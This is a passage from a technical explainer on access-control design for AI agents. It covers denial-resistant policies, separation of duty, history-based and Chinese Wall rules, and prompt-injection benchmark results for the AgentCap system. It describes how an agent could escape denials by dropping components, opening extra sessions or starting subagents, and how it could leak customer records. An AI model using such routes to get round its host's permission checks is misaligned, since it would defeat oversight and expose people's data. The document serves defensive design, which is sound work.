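Monotonicity is a related but stricter property. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, call a policy monotonic if removing information never improves the decision. They use an ordering in which an inconclusive result ranks below both permit and deny, and neither of those ranks above the other. Under a monotonic policy, removing an attribute can make a decision inconclusive but can never turn a denial into a permit or a permit into a denial. The policy that permits French nationals is resistant but not monotonic, because a permit becomes a denial if someone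 with both nationalities leaves out the French one.

### Which restrictions secure resistance

Crampton and Morisset's 2011 paper offers two ways to prevent attribute hiding, each with a proof. One relies on whoever supplies the attributes and the other on whoever writes the policies.

In the first approach, the attribute source must supply either all the values of an attribute or none. Policy authors must also avoid optional conditions, which treat a missing attribute as a mismatch. Under these restrictions, removing information can only add possible outcomes. If permit is the only possible outcome of a partial request, it is also the only possible outcome of the full request. Policy authors can still use deny-overrides.

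An agent that can switch components individually violates the first requirement, because it can deactivate C and leave R active. The requirement would hold only if the agent had to drop all of its components or none, and then there would be little reason to divide its permissions among them.

The second approach makes no assumption about the source of the attributes. Instead, it bans negations such as "the employer is not B" from conditions and requires policies to combine results differently. Deny still outweighs permit, but so does "not applicable". Policy authors may use an operator that swaps permit and deny, or one that turns "not applicable" into deny, but not both in the same policy. Expressing deny-overrides requires both operators, so policy authors have to give it up.

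Suppose the host has one policy with a rule for R that permits web.send and a rule for C that denies it. Under the new combination, the outcomes are:

- With R and C active, permit and deny give deny.
- With only R active, permit and not applicable give not applicable, which the host treats as a refusal.
- With only C active, not applicable and deny give deny.

The agent can no longer gain web.send by dropping C, because it can no longer use web.send at all. The new combination treats a missing prohibition as grounds for denial, and under {R} it can't distinguish an agent that dropped C to escape its denial from one that never needed C.

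Griesmayer and Morisset add simpler rules for recognising resistant policies. A policy is resistant if it can never return permit, or if it has no conditions and so treats every request alike. Combining two resistant policies so that "not applicable" outweighs permit produces another resistant policy. They also built a tool that looks for pairs of requests that break resistance.

### Inconclusive results must not become permits

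These guarantees hold only if the enforcement point refuses every request that could have an outcome other than permit. Griesmayer and Morisset note that XACML lets implementers decide how to treat inconclusive results. A cautious implementer refuses them all, but another might allow any request for which permit is a possible outcome.

An enforcement point that makes the less cautious choice, allowing a request that could result in either permit or deny, undermines even a resistant policy. For example, the policy that permits French nationals is resistant and denies an Austrian. If the Austrian supplies no nationality, the possible outcomes are permit and deny, so the enforcement point lets them in.

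A drawback of refusing inconclusive requests is that systems designed for monotonicity produce more of them. Crampton and Morisset say that the enforcement point must then either ask the requester for more attributes or deny the request. For an agent, an inconclusive result might occur because the host cannot read a component's configuration file. If the file for C is damaged, the host should refuse web.send until it can read the file, even though R permits web.send, because the file may contain a denial.

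### Why free switching and changing permissions do not fit together

The papers above are about people who withhold information. Two arguments, not taken from those papers, show what this problem implies for an agent that can switch any component on or off.

Under deny-overrides, a component's denial matters only if another component permits the same operation. In that case, the agent can keep the component that permits the operation and switch off every other component that denies it. (A component could also deny something that it permits itself, but its author could have got the same result by leaving the permission out.) So each denial in a component that the agent can freely switch on or off is either redundant or escapable.

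The second argument also applies to permissions. Suppose the company wants to guarantee that the agent can never widen E(A) by activating or dropping a component. Take any active set A and any component c outside it.

1. Activating c must not add an operation, so E(A ∪ {c}) ⊆ E(A).
2. Dropping c again must not add an operation, so E(A) ⊆ E(A ∪ {c}).
3. Each set contains the other, so E(A ∪ {c}) = E(A).
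4. The agent can reach any active set by starting with none and activating components one at a time. By step 3, the effective permissions stay the same throughout, so E(A) = E(∅) for every A.

If neither activating nor deactivating a component can ever widen the effective permissions, they must be the same for every active set. With the formula in the running example, E(∅) is empty, so the agent could never do anything. If the host also gave the agent some permissions that did not come from components, the agent would always have exactly those permissions.

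The proof holds for any formula, so replacing deny-overrides with another combining rule cannot avoid the result. It does assume that the agent can reverse every move. If the agent can activate C but not drop it, then by going from {R} to {R, C} it loses web.send and cannot get it back, even though E(A) still depends on the active set.

A company that wants permissions to vary with the set of active roles must therefore accept that some role changes widen them. It can control when the agent gains a permission by having the host guard those changes, for example by asking a person to approve them. Or it can cap the total the agent can gain by setting a limit on permissions that applies whichever roles the agent activates.

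As the previous section showed, the host needs to check only activation if components contain only permissions, but a component like C requires checks on both activation and dropping. If the host instead grants a fixed set of permissions and components contain only denials, it needs to check only dropping.

The closest published result is a theorem in Crampton and Morisset's 2012 paper. It shows that if a policy language can express every possible policy, every policy in it is monotonic, and it has more than one possible decision, then no request can count as containing less information than another. Otherwise, a policy could give the less informative request a better decision, and that policy would not be monotonic. The theorem applies to a whole language and covers only the removal of information, whereas the argument above applies to a single agent and covers changes in both directions.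 In both cases, a guarantee against gaining access rules out policies that people might want.

### What negative authorizations do to roles

The standard RBAC model avoids such escapes by leaving out negative permissions, also called negative authorizations. Some researchers have added them, including Al-Kahtani and Sandhu, who in 2004 proposed negative authorization for a form of RBAC in which rules assign users to roles.

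If roles can contain denials, switching off a role is not always the cautious choice. Someone who does so to limit the damage from a mistake may gain permissions instead.

The user can also avoid a denial without dropping a role, because RBAC allows several sessions at once. An agent with this freedom could leave C active in one session and open a second session with only R. The denial of web.send would then apply only in the first session. A host that guards only DropActiveRole would miss this, so it would also need to check the roles that a new session starts with.

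When an administrator takes away a role that contains a denial, the user may gain permissions, whereas losing an ordinary role can only reduce the user's permissions or leave them unchanged. Suppose the company decides its agent no longer needs customer data and removes C from the agent's assigned components. The agent can no longer read the customer database, but the company has also removed the only rule that stopped it from sending data out.

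A denial inside a role limits the person or agent that holds the role only in sessions where the role is active, so an agent can escape the denial by switching the role off. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues avoided this by treating a denial of access as a constraint on the system. A constraint does not belong to any role, so users cannot remove it by changing which roles are active.

### Denials or permissions only?

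The best argument for denials is that they make exceptions easy to write. OASIS gives the example of a company that lets all its vice presidents see unpublished financial data except Joe, who has a ceremonial title and can be indiscreet. One denial covers Joe without changing the rule for the others. Similarly, a developer who wants to exclude one of an agent's 200 tools can write one denial instead of 199 permissions. OASIS kept negative rules in the draft because it considers them extremely efficient in certain cases, but it advises avoiding them if possible.

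OASIS gives missing attributes as one reason for caution. The other is that the group from which an exception is made can change. In its example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change source code. The department then merges with one that has administrative assistants. The company wants to treat them like secretaries, but the exception does not mention them, so they gain the right to change source code. An agent's list of tools can grow in the same way. If a developer has permitted every tool except web.send, and an update adds a second tool that can send data out, the agent can use it immediately. If the developer had instead listed the permitted tools, the agent could not use the new one until someone added it to the list.

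If the company controls the attributes, OASIS prefers to make ceremonial vice presidents a separate group and write permissions for each group. Similarly, a developer can put web.send in its own component, S, and leave only file.read in R. The agent then gets web.send only when it activates S, and dropping any component can only reduce what it can do.

This removes the escape but brings back the problem that C's denial was meant to solve. If C contains only db.read, the agent can activate S and C together and have both db.read and web.send, because neither component contains a denial that would prevent it.

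It is still better to put only permissions in components that an agent can switch freely. A denial in such a component looks like a protection, but the agent can remove it, and it makes dropping a component as risky as activating one. If the company never wants the agent to send data out, it can use a fixed denial, which applies whichever components are active. If it objects only to the agent having db.read and web.send together, the host needs a rule about which components may be active at the same time.

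## What does separating duties within a session prevent?

A company can let its agent read the customer database or send data out, but forbid it from doing both at the same time. Such rules come from separation of duty, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone.

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of an employee who can both create and approve purchase orders. That employee can approve a phony order and keep the money. If creating and approving an order requires two people, they must conspire to commit the fraud, and the risk of discovery is much higher. Ferraiolo and colleagues say the purpose of separating duties is to ensure that fraud and major errors cannot happen without deliberate collusion. To make collusion less likely, organizations give the separate tasks to people with different skills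 or divergent interests.

Separating duties also protects against accidents and deception. Simon and Zurko trace the principle to R. Needham's 1973 remark that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Deception is probably the most pressing of these risks for an agent that reads untrusted web pages.

### Static and dynamic rules

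Both standard forms of separation of duty use a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of conflicting roles and n is a number from 2 up to the size of the set.

- **Static separation of duty:** no user may be assigned n or more roles from rs.
- **Dynamic separation of duty:** no session may have n or more roles from rs active.

The dynamic rule allows fewer than n roles from the set rs to be active in a session. If A is the session's set of active roles, the rule is |A ∩ rs| < n, which Li and colleagues give as a shorter equivalent of the standard's formula.

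In one example of a static rule from the 2001 proposal, a billing clerk may not also be an accounts receivable clerk, so n is 2. In another, nobody may have three of the four roles that make up the purchasing function, so n is 3 and an employee may have any two.

The proposal illustrates the dynamic rule with an employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. Supervisors acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. The employee must drop the cashier role before activating the supervisor role, which forces them to close the drawer first. A static rule would also prevent the conflict, but then the employee could never do both jobs.

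The system enforces a dynamic rule in CreateSession, which must not start a session with a forbidden combination of roles, and in AddActiveRole, which must reject any role that would complete one. DropActiveRole needs no check, because dropping a role cannot increase the number of active conflicting roles.

### The rule in the running example

If the company adopts the rule ({D, L}, 2), its agent cannot have the development and release components active together. Without the rule, the four components allow 16 active sets. Four of these contain both D and L, so the rule leaves 12.

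The agent now never has file.write and deploy at the same time. If it reads a malicious instruction while D is active, telling it to release the software, it must drop D and activate L before it can comply. The host can record that switch or ask a person to approve it.

A second rule, ({R, C}, 2), would keep web.send and db.read apart. The agent can remove C's denial by dropping C, but the exclusion rule belongs to the host and applies whatever the agent activates. It also blocks more than the denial did, because R and C could previously be active together with only web.send blocked. If the company has moved web.send into the separate component S described earlier, it can use ({S, C}, 2) instead and let the agent use the rest of R alongside C.

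These rules count roles, regardless of what the roles permit. If a developer adds deploy to D by mistake, D alone lets the agent write and release code, and ({D, L}, 2) does not prevent it. Ahn and Sandhu therefore argue, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, that defining conflicts between permissions gives greater assurance. In the running example, the host would check that E(A) never contains both file.write and deploy. This check would also catch a role that inherits both permissions from other roles.

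### Using conflicting roles one after another

The agent can still write code and release it by switching roles in between:

| Step | What the agent does | Active set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activates D | {D} |
| 2 | Changes app.py with file.write | {D} |
| 3 | Drops D | ∅ |
| 4 | Activates L | {L} |
| 5 | Releases the changed software with deploy | {L} |

The agent never has both roles active at once, so it follows the rule at every step and still completes the whole task alone. Simon and Zurko point out the same weakness with purchase orders, where someone can create an order in one role and later approve it in the other.

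Static rules can fail in a similar way over longer periods. *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, by Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that forbids anyone to be both a teller and an auditor. A teller gives up that job, becomes an auditor and takes part in the annual audit of the cash they handled. This doesn't break the rule because they never held both roles at once.

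The cashier example works better because dropping the cashier role means closing the drawer, so the employee cannot use the supervisor role on an open drawer. When an agent drops D, the file stays changed, and the agent can then use L to release it.

### Using a second session

Ferraiolo and colleagues write that dynamic separation limits the roles a user can activate "within or across" their sessions. Their formula, however, applies to each session separately. A user can activate D in one session and L in another without violating the formula, although the written description seems to rule this out.

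Later authors have read the standard both ways. Li and colleagues take the rule to cover one session, while Chadwick and colleagues take it to cover one or more. To cover them all, a system would have to combine the active roles from every session the user has open and count the conflicting ones:

|(⋃ A(s)) ∩ rs| < n, with the union taken over every open session s of the user

This works only if the system knows which sessions belong to the same user. Simon and Zurko ran into this problem with Adage, their authorization toolkit. A person may have several authenticated identities, and Adage cannot be certain that an administrator has linked them all.

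Subagents create the same problem. If the host registers each subagent as a new user, an agent with D active can start a subagent with L active and tell it to release the code. Neither has both roles, so they satisfy even the formula that covers all of a user's sessions. The host could prevent this by counting a subagent's active roles towards its parent's total.

### What the model remembers

The rule ({R, C}, 2) does not prevent the leak described earlier, in which the agent reads customer records under C, switches to R and sends them out. The model keeps the records in its context, so unlike in the release example, nothing outside the agent has to change between the steps.

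Adage partly addresses this problem by giving each process a fixed label that lists the roles active when it started. If the user drops a role, existing processes keep their labels, and work that needs fewer roles runs in new processes. For an agent, the closest thing to a process is a model's context. Once a context has included customer records, it would remain subject to C's restrictions, and work under R would start in a new context. This helps only if the records cannot leave the old context, for example through a file or in instructions to a subagent.

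### Rules that look at history

Simon and Zurko describe three stronger forms of dynamic separation:

- **Object-based separation** lets a user have conflicting roles active together, but the user may not act on any object they have already acted on.
- **Operational separation** lets a user have several conflicting roles only if those roles together do not permit every action in a complete business task.
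- **History-based separation** lets a user's roles cover a complete task, but the user may not perform all of its actions on the same object or collection of objects.

Object-based separation can be too strict because it forbids a harmless second action on the same object, such as an agent editing a file a second time. Operational separation can also be too strict because it stops an employee from creating one order and approving a different one. Simon and Zurko proposed history-based separation to avoid both problems.

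To enforce this separation, the system records who performed which action on which object, and Adage's rules can refer to that record. In one example, a user may approve a purchase order only if someone else has created it, which also ensures that nobody approves an order that does not exist. A longer version requires two different approvers before anyone can ship the order.

With such rules, it matters much less which roles are active. Simon and Zurko note that a user with every role active would be no more powerful than one who had to keep switching between them, because the same record limits both. They still see switching roles off as a way to limit the damage from mistakes and Trojan horses.

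In *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition*, Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo formally defined many of these properties and worked out how they relate. Ahn and Sandhu criticized that work for omitting rules about single sessions and role hierarchies. The standard RBAC model cannot express object-based separation, according to Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*.

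### Running both sequences through history-based separation

Two rules in the style of Adage would stop the agent's two sequences:

- A user may deploy a release only if that user has never used file.write on any file in it.
- A user may use web.send only if that user has never used db.read on the customer database.

In the release sequence, the host records at step 2 that the agent changed app.py. At step 5 it refuses the agent's deployment because the release contains app.py. Another user can still deploy that release, and the agent can deploy releases it did not write. In the customer data sequence, the host records that the agent read the database and later refuses web.send. Dropping a role does not erase either record. Opening another session does not erase them either, provided that the host keeps one record for the agent across all its sessions.

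The host needs more information than a simple exclusion rule requires. For the release, it needs a record of which files were included. The data rule must also connect actions on two different objects, the database and the outside address, so a rule about repeated actions on one object would miss the leak.

The data rule has a serious drawback as written. After a single database read, the agent could never use web.send again. Chadwick and colleagues address this by tying each rule to a business context, such as one tax refund or one audit period. They write a rule as MMER(rs, m, BC), where MMER stands for multi-session mutually exclusive roles. Nobody may activate m or more roles from the set rs within the business context BC, however many sessions it spans. For the bank, the rule is:

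MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=\*, Period=!")

The asterisk applies the rule across all branches together, and the exclamation mark applies it to each audit period separately. So a teller cannot audit any branch in the same period but may in a later one. The system can delete its records when the period ends.

The company could similarly write MMER({D, L}, 2, "Release=!"). An agent that activated D for one release could not activate L for that release, but could for the next. Each request includes the business context it belongs to. The agent should not supply that value itself, or it could present its own code as part of a different release. It is harder to choose how long the data rule should last. The records may still be in the model's context when a task ends, so the rule should last at least as long as that context does.

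### The Chinese Wall

The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash modelled in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), also bases decisions on history. It comes from financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. An analyst with inside information about one oil company must not see inside information about another.

The model groups files into company datasets and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may read any dataset, but after reading one, can never read the others in its class. For example, an analyst who has read Oil Company A's data can still read a bank's data, but not Oil Company B's. To enforce this, the system keeps a table of which users have accessed which files.

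Brewer and Nash insist that this history be kept for each person. If the system kept a separate history for each combination of user and process, an analyst could read two competitors' data by using two programs. For the same reason, an agent should not get an empty history by starting a subagent that reports back to it.

A second rule restricts writing, because information can also leak indirectly. For example, one analyst might have access to Oil Company A and a bank, while another has access to Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it there. The rule therefore prevents users from writing to a dataset if they can read confidential information from another.

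Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that this write rule makes people's jobs impossible, because a consultant who has read two companies' data can no longer write anything into the system. But Sandhu found the restriction acceptable for an individual program. A consultant could use one program for the bank and another for the oil company, each confined to one dataset. The rule is meant to stop Trojan horses, and the firm has to trust its consultants anyway, since a dishonest one could leak secrets by telephone.

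An agent's context is more like one of these programs than like the consultant, because untrusted text can misdirect it and it can't communicate outside the system unless the host provides a way. The write rule is therefore reasonable for a context, even though it was too strict for people.

In the running example, a context that had read the customer database could not use web.send, because that would write customer data outside its dataset. It could not write to the project's files either, which prevents the agent from saving customer records there, reading them in another session with R active and sending them out. The release sequence would still succeed, because the source code and the release both belong to the company's own software, so no datasets conflict.

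| Rule | D writes code, then L deploys it | C reads records, then R sends them |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic separation | Allows it | Allows it |
| Object-based | Stops it if the host treats the release as the same object as its files | Allows it, because the objects differ |
| Operational | Stops it by never giving one agent both roles, if writing and deploying make up the whole task | Stops it only if the company defines reading and sending as a complete task |
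| History-based, with the two rules above | Stops it | Stops it |
| Chinese Wall | Allows it | Stops it |

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies exclusion rules to agents' tool calls. Its system, AgentCap, checks each call a model proposes and, if the call passes, issues a capability, here a signed token that permits one action on one resource for a short time. In an example from the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

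A policy author puts capabilities into exclusion groups and lists which groups an agent may not hold together. Before issuing a token, AgentCap checks whether it would create a forbidden combination with capabilities already held in the same session. This is close to dynamic separation of duty, with capabilities in place of roles. AgentCap turns a rule that names three groups into three rules about pairs, so an author cannot allow any two of those groups while forbidding all three together.

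AgentCap also checks other conditions, including the purpose the model declares, whether the agent already holds any prerequisite capabilities, and where sensitive arguments came from. For example, it rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content. Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score, and by default AgentCap revokes all of the agent's capabilities and isolates it after three refusals in a row.

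A separate tool checks the policy before anyone deploys it. For a customer-service agent with eight capabilities, it classified six of the 28 possible pairs as prohibited. No permitted combination gave the agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The tool also showed that the agent could never delete a customer, because the prerequisites for that capability conflicted with the exclusion rules.

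Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks in which attackers try to hijack an agent through text from tools. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and user tasks, and finalized them before the tests.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
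|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the reductions in successful attacks are large. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only changed the text of its reply, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. The others exploited arguments or data fields that the policy did not cover.

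All the checks ran together, so it is hard to tell how much the exclusion rules contributed to these results. In a separate test of exclusion alone, AgentCap blocked both of the forbidden combinations tried. That confirms the check works, but two attempts give little idea of how often it would matter in practice.

The exclusion rules also seem to leave the gaps described above. They apply to capabilities held at the same time in one session. Once a token for reading the database expires, it presumably no longer conflicts with a token for sending data, although the model still has the records in its context. The check on arguments may stop the agent from sending the records to an address an attacker chose. But it tracks whether an argument comes from a trusted source, and a customer record can come from a trusted source and still be confidential. Suresh and Gao do not track information through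 persistent memory or between contexts, which they leave to future work.

### Are two instances of one model two parties?

Under the history-based rule for releases, an agent can't deploy code it wrote. The cheapest alternative is to have a second instance of the same model review the code and then release it. This separates duties only if the two instances are unlikely to fail together.

Two instances of the same model are a poor pair for separating duties by the usual criteria. Organizations separate duties between people with different skills or divergent interests, and the two instances have the same training. Ahn and Sandhu point out that a company might not let members of one family prepare and approve the same purchase order. Their language therefore lets an administrator declare certain users to be conflicting. Two instances of the same model would be natural candidates for such a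 declaration.

But the two instances can have different contexts. In discussing the Chinese Wall, Sandhu treats a consultant whose program contains a Trojan horse as its victim, not an accomplice. Similarly, a malicious web page may mislead the instance that writes the code without reaching the one that deploys it. The host can also keep the two instances' permissions separate. In Suresh and Gao's tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

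In the AgentDojo tests without AgentCap, 33.23% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. If an attack had to fool two instances, and its chances against each were independent, about 11% would succeed. If the same attacks fooled both instances, the rate would stay at about 33%. Each condition was run only once, so the results do not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

The FORTIS experiment described earlier suggests that models can make many of the same mistakes even without an attacker. When the wording of a request suggested a broader scope than necessary, each of the ten models failed on at least 75.3% of the requests, so any two must have failed together on at least half. FORTIS tested how models choose skills, not how they review each other's work, but the overlap suggests that using a different model as the reviewer may not help enough if it sees the same misleading request.

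A second instance therefore helps most when the deception reaches only one instance's context. Even then, the reviewer has to read the first instance's code, and a comment or commit message could contain an attacker's instructions. A company that relies on separation of duty to catch bad releases should not count the two instances as two parties. It should require approval from a person, or at least a set of tests that neither instance can edit.

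## How can one work out everything an agent could come to do?

If D (development) and L (release) may not be active together, 12 of the 16 active sets in the running example remain. A reviewer can list what each one permits, where R is the research component and C the customer data component:

| Active set | Effective permissions |
|---|---|
| ∅ | none |
| {R} | file.read, web.send |
| {D} | file.read, file.write |
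| {L} | deploy |
| {C} | db.read |
| {R, D} | file.read, file.write, web.send |
| {R, L} | file.read, web.send, deploy |
| {R, C} | file.read, db.read |
| {D, C} | file.read, file.write, db.read |
| {L, C} | deploy, db.read |
| {R, D, C} | file.read, file.write, db.read |
| {R, L, C} | file.read, deploy, db.read |

Six of these sets permit db.read and three permit web.send, but none permits both. The agent can still read customer records under {R, C}, drop C, and send them out under {R}. The list covers only what the agent can do at one moment, so a review also has to cover what it can do over a sequence of active sets.

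### Counting sets and sequences

With n components there are 2ⁿ active sets, or about a million for 20 components and 1.1 trillion for 40. Exclusion rules reduce the number, but often not enough. Ten rules that divide 20 components into exclusive pairs still leave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets, because each pair can be in three states. The number of switching sequences grows even faster. An agent with four components and no exclusion rules can make ten switches in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and it can make more than ten switches.

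A reviewer can answer some questions without listing everything, such as whether any allowed active set permits two particular operations at once. Any such set contains a component that permits the first operation and a component that permits the second, and these may be the same component. Removing all the other components breaks no exclusion rule and adds no denial, so both operations remain available. The reviewer therefore needs to check only single components and pairs, which comes to 820 sets for 40 components.

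Sequences are also easy to work out when the agent can switch freely. It can activate any component alone, so over time it can use every operation that at least one component permits without also denying. In the running example, it can use all five operations in any order.

If the host's rules depend on the agent's past actions, the reviewer has to include the host's record of those actions in each state. A rule against using web.send after db.read requires only one fact, whether the agent has read the customer database. Combining this fact with the 12 active sets gives 24 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles that number. A program can start from the initial state, follow every move the host allows, and find any route to a forbidden action, however long.

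### Choosing roles for a task

Hosts also face the opposite question, which is which roles to activate for a task that needs certain permissions. Researchers call this the user authorization query problem. Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis*, define it as a search for a set of roles that meets four conditions:

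- It contains at most k_r roles.
- It obeys every exclusion rule.
- Its permissions include all those the task requires and none outside a stated upper limit.
- It has at most k_p permissions that the task does not require.

For example, suppose a task requires file.read and deploy. L supplies deploy, and either R or D supplies file.read, but D and L may not be active together. That leaves R and L, which also bring web.send. The query has a solution if k_p is 1 and none if k_p is 0. (This leaves C aside, because the problem as defined has no denials.)

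The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Crampton and colleagues found that a small k_r or a small k_p is unlikely to help by itself, even without exclusion rules. The problem does become easier when few roles have permissions the task doesn't require. If there are no exclusion rules and no limit on the number of roles, the host can activate all the other roles without adding unneeded permissions, and only has to try combinations of these few. With 40 skills, eight of which carry extra permissions, it would try 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

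With exclusion rules, they found a fast algorithm only for quite restricted cases, in which each rule covers few roles, no role appears in two rules, and roles share few permissions. They conclude that general algorithms are unlikely to be reasonably fast on all the variants that arise in practice.

For an agent with ten components, a host can try all 1,024 sets. The difficulty of the search matters more for large skill libraries, and only when the host wants one active set for the whole task, because an agent that can switch sets between tool calls doesn't need all its permissions at once.

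### Agents that can edit permissions

So far, the contents of the components have been fixed. If the agent can edit components or create new ones, there may be infinitely many possible configurations. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this general kind, whether someone could eventually obtain a given right.

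Their model is a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another program the right to read the file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not contain it.

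The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, out of access rights:

1. One subject stands for each cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks the position of the machine's head and its current state.
3. Each command carries out one move of the machine by deleting and adding rights. When the machine reaches the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.
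4. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary protection system will leak a right.

People may still be able to analyse a particular agent. Harrison and colleagues compare this to proving that a particular programming language grammar is unambiguous, which people can do even though no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. For many agents the answer is obvious. An agent that can write anything into R's permissions can obtain every operation the host offers, and an agent that starts without deploy cannot obtain it if no rule ever grants it. The difficult cases are those in which editing depends on conditions that earlier edits can satisfy.

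If no new subjects or objects can be created, the question is decidable, because the table has a fixed size and finitely many possible contents. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is then PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe that the hardest instances take exponential time. In the running example, each of the four components has two yes-or-no entries for each of five operations, one for permitting it and one for denying it. These 40 entries allow about 1.1 trillion configurations.

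Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, correct two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also question its definition of a leak, which counts adding a right to a cell that did not contain it immediately before, even if the right had been there earlier and was removed. They think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant to count only a right that was absent from the cell at the start, and they prove that safety is undecidable under that definition too. The second definition also suits agents better, because under the first, an agent that dropped D and activated it again would have leaked file.write to itself.

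### Changing who holds a role

Systems in which administrators assign people to roles under fixed rules fall between free activation and unrestricted editing. Jha, Li and colleagues studied one widely used model of such systems in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*. A rule might let a certain administrator assign the loan officer role to any employee who is not a cashier. Other rules say who can remove people from roles, and exclusion rules forbid certain combinations of roles. The question is whether a given user could ever get a given role if some administrators cannot be trusted.

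In one example, nobody at a bank may be both a cashier and a loan officer. A cashier called Carl can still become a loan officer, but only if one administrator removes him from the cashier role, another makes him an employee, and a third assigns him the new role.

The general problem is PSPACE-complete because the shortest route to a role may be exponentially long. A user may have to gain and lose the same roles many times to satisfy conditions that require some roles to be present and others absent. If nobody can remove roles, each assignment happens at most once, so routes are short and the problem is NP-complete. It becomes easy in two cases:

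- **No condition requires a role to be absent, and there are no exclusion rules.** More roles can then only help, so a program can keep adding roles until nothing new becomes available.
- **Assignments have no conditions, even if there are exclusion rules.** The program removes every role it can and then tries to assign the one it wants.

These results are about editing assignments, but activation can be described in the same form, with components in place of roles and switching in place of assigning and removing. The standard AddActiveRole restricts the activation of assigned roles only through the exclusion rules, so free switching belongs to the second easy case. If the host adds conditions, such as permitting L only while a testing component is active and D is not, the harder results should apply.

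| What the agent can change | Can an algorithm always tell whether it can reach a permission? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The active set, freely, subject to exclusion rules | Yes | Easy |
| The active set, if activating a component can require others to be active or inactive | Yes | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the agent cannot drop components |
| The contents of a fixed list of components | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
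| The contents, plus new components or agents without limit | No | Undecidable |

Typical cases may be easier than the worst case. Jha and colleagues tested NuSMV, a program that searches the states of a model for a violation, and XSB, a logic programming system, with and without first removing rules that could never apply or could not affect the question. On an instance with 100 roles and 250 rules, NuSMV had not finished after 30 minutes without this step, and XSB ran out of memory. With it, 20 rules remained and both finished in under a second. A smaller instance, with 25 roles and 79 rules, was harder. After the removal, 57 rules remained, NuSMV needed 73 seconds, and XSB again ran out of memory.

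Their analysis assumes that the rules cannot change who holds the administrative roles and that only trusted users change what roles permit. An agent that can edit its own components breaks one or both assumptions. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato explain in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that without separate administrators, the only known method was to track every user at once, which produced too many states for practical tools. If only user assignments can change, the problem remains in PSPACE even without this separation, but a company will find it much easier to review an agent that has no administrative permissions.

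A small edit to an agent's permissions can allow actions it should not take and block ones it should. In an example from *Agenra*, a language for agents' permissions, a task may delete objects A and B once each, with a separate permission for each. Someone then extends the first permission, which covered B, to cover A as well. If the system uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent may then be unable to delete B, although it can delete A twice. *Agenra* (2026) therefore checks both that a revision admits no forbidden effects and that legitimate work can still finish. On 51 test revisions, its checks certified all 21 that preserved both properties and none of the 30 that did not.

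A review is valid only for the configuration the reviewer examined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a self-modifying agent may have a different configuration by its next call. One proposal is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change to these requires a new authorization.

All these analyses work out what an agent is allowed to do, which is a different problem from predicting what it will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs one program and starts the dangerous one only if the first finishes. The agent's permissions never change in this proof, so the result applies even to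 an agent with a fixed configuration. With limits on memory and running time, prediction is possible in principle but PSPACE-complete. If a component permits arbitrary shell commands, a list of reachable permissions is therefore little help in predicting what the agent will do with them.

### Searching for denials that an agent can escape

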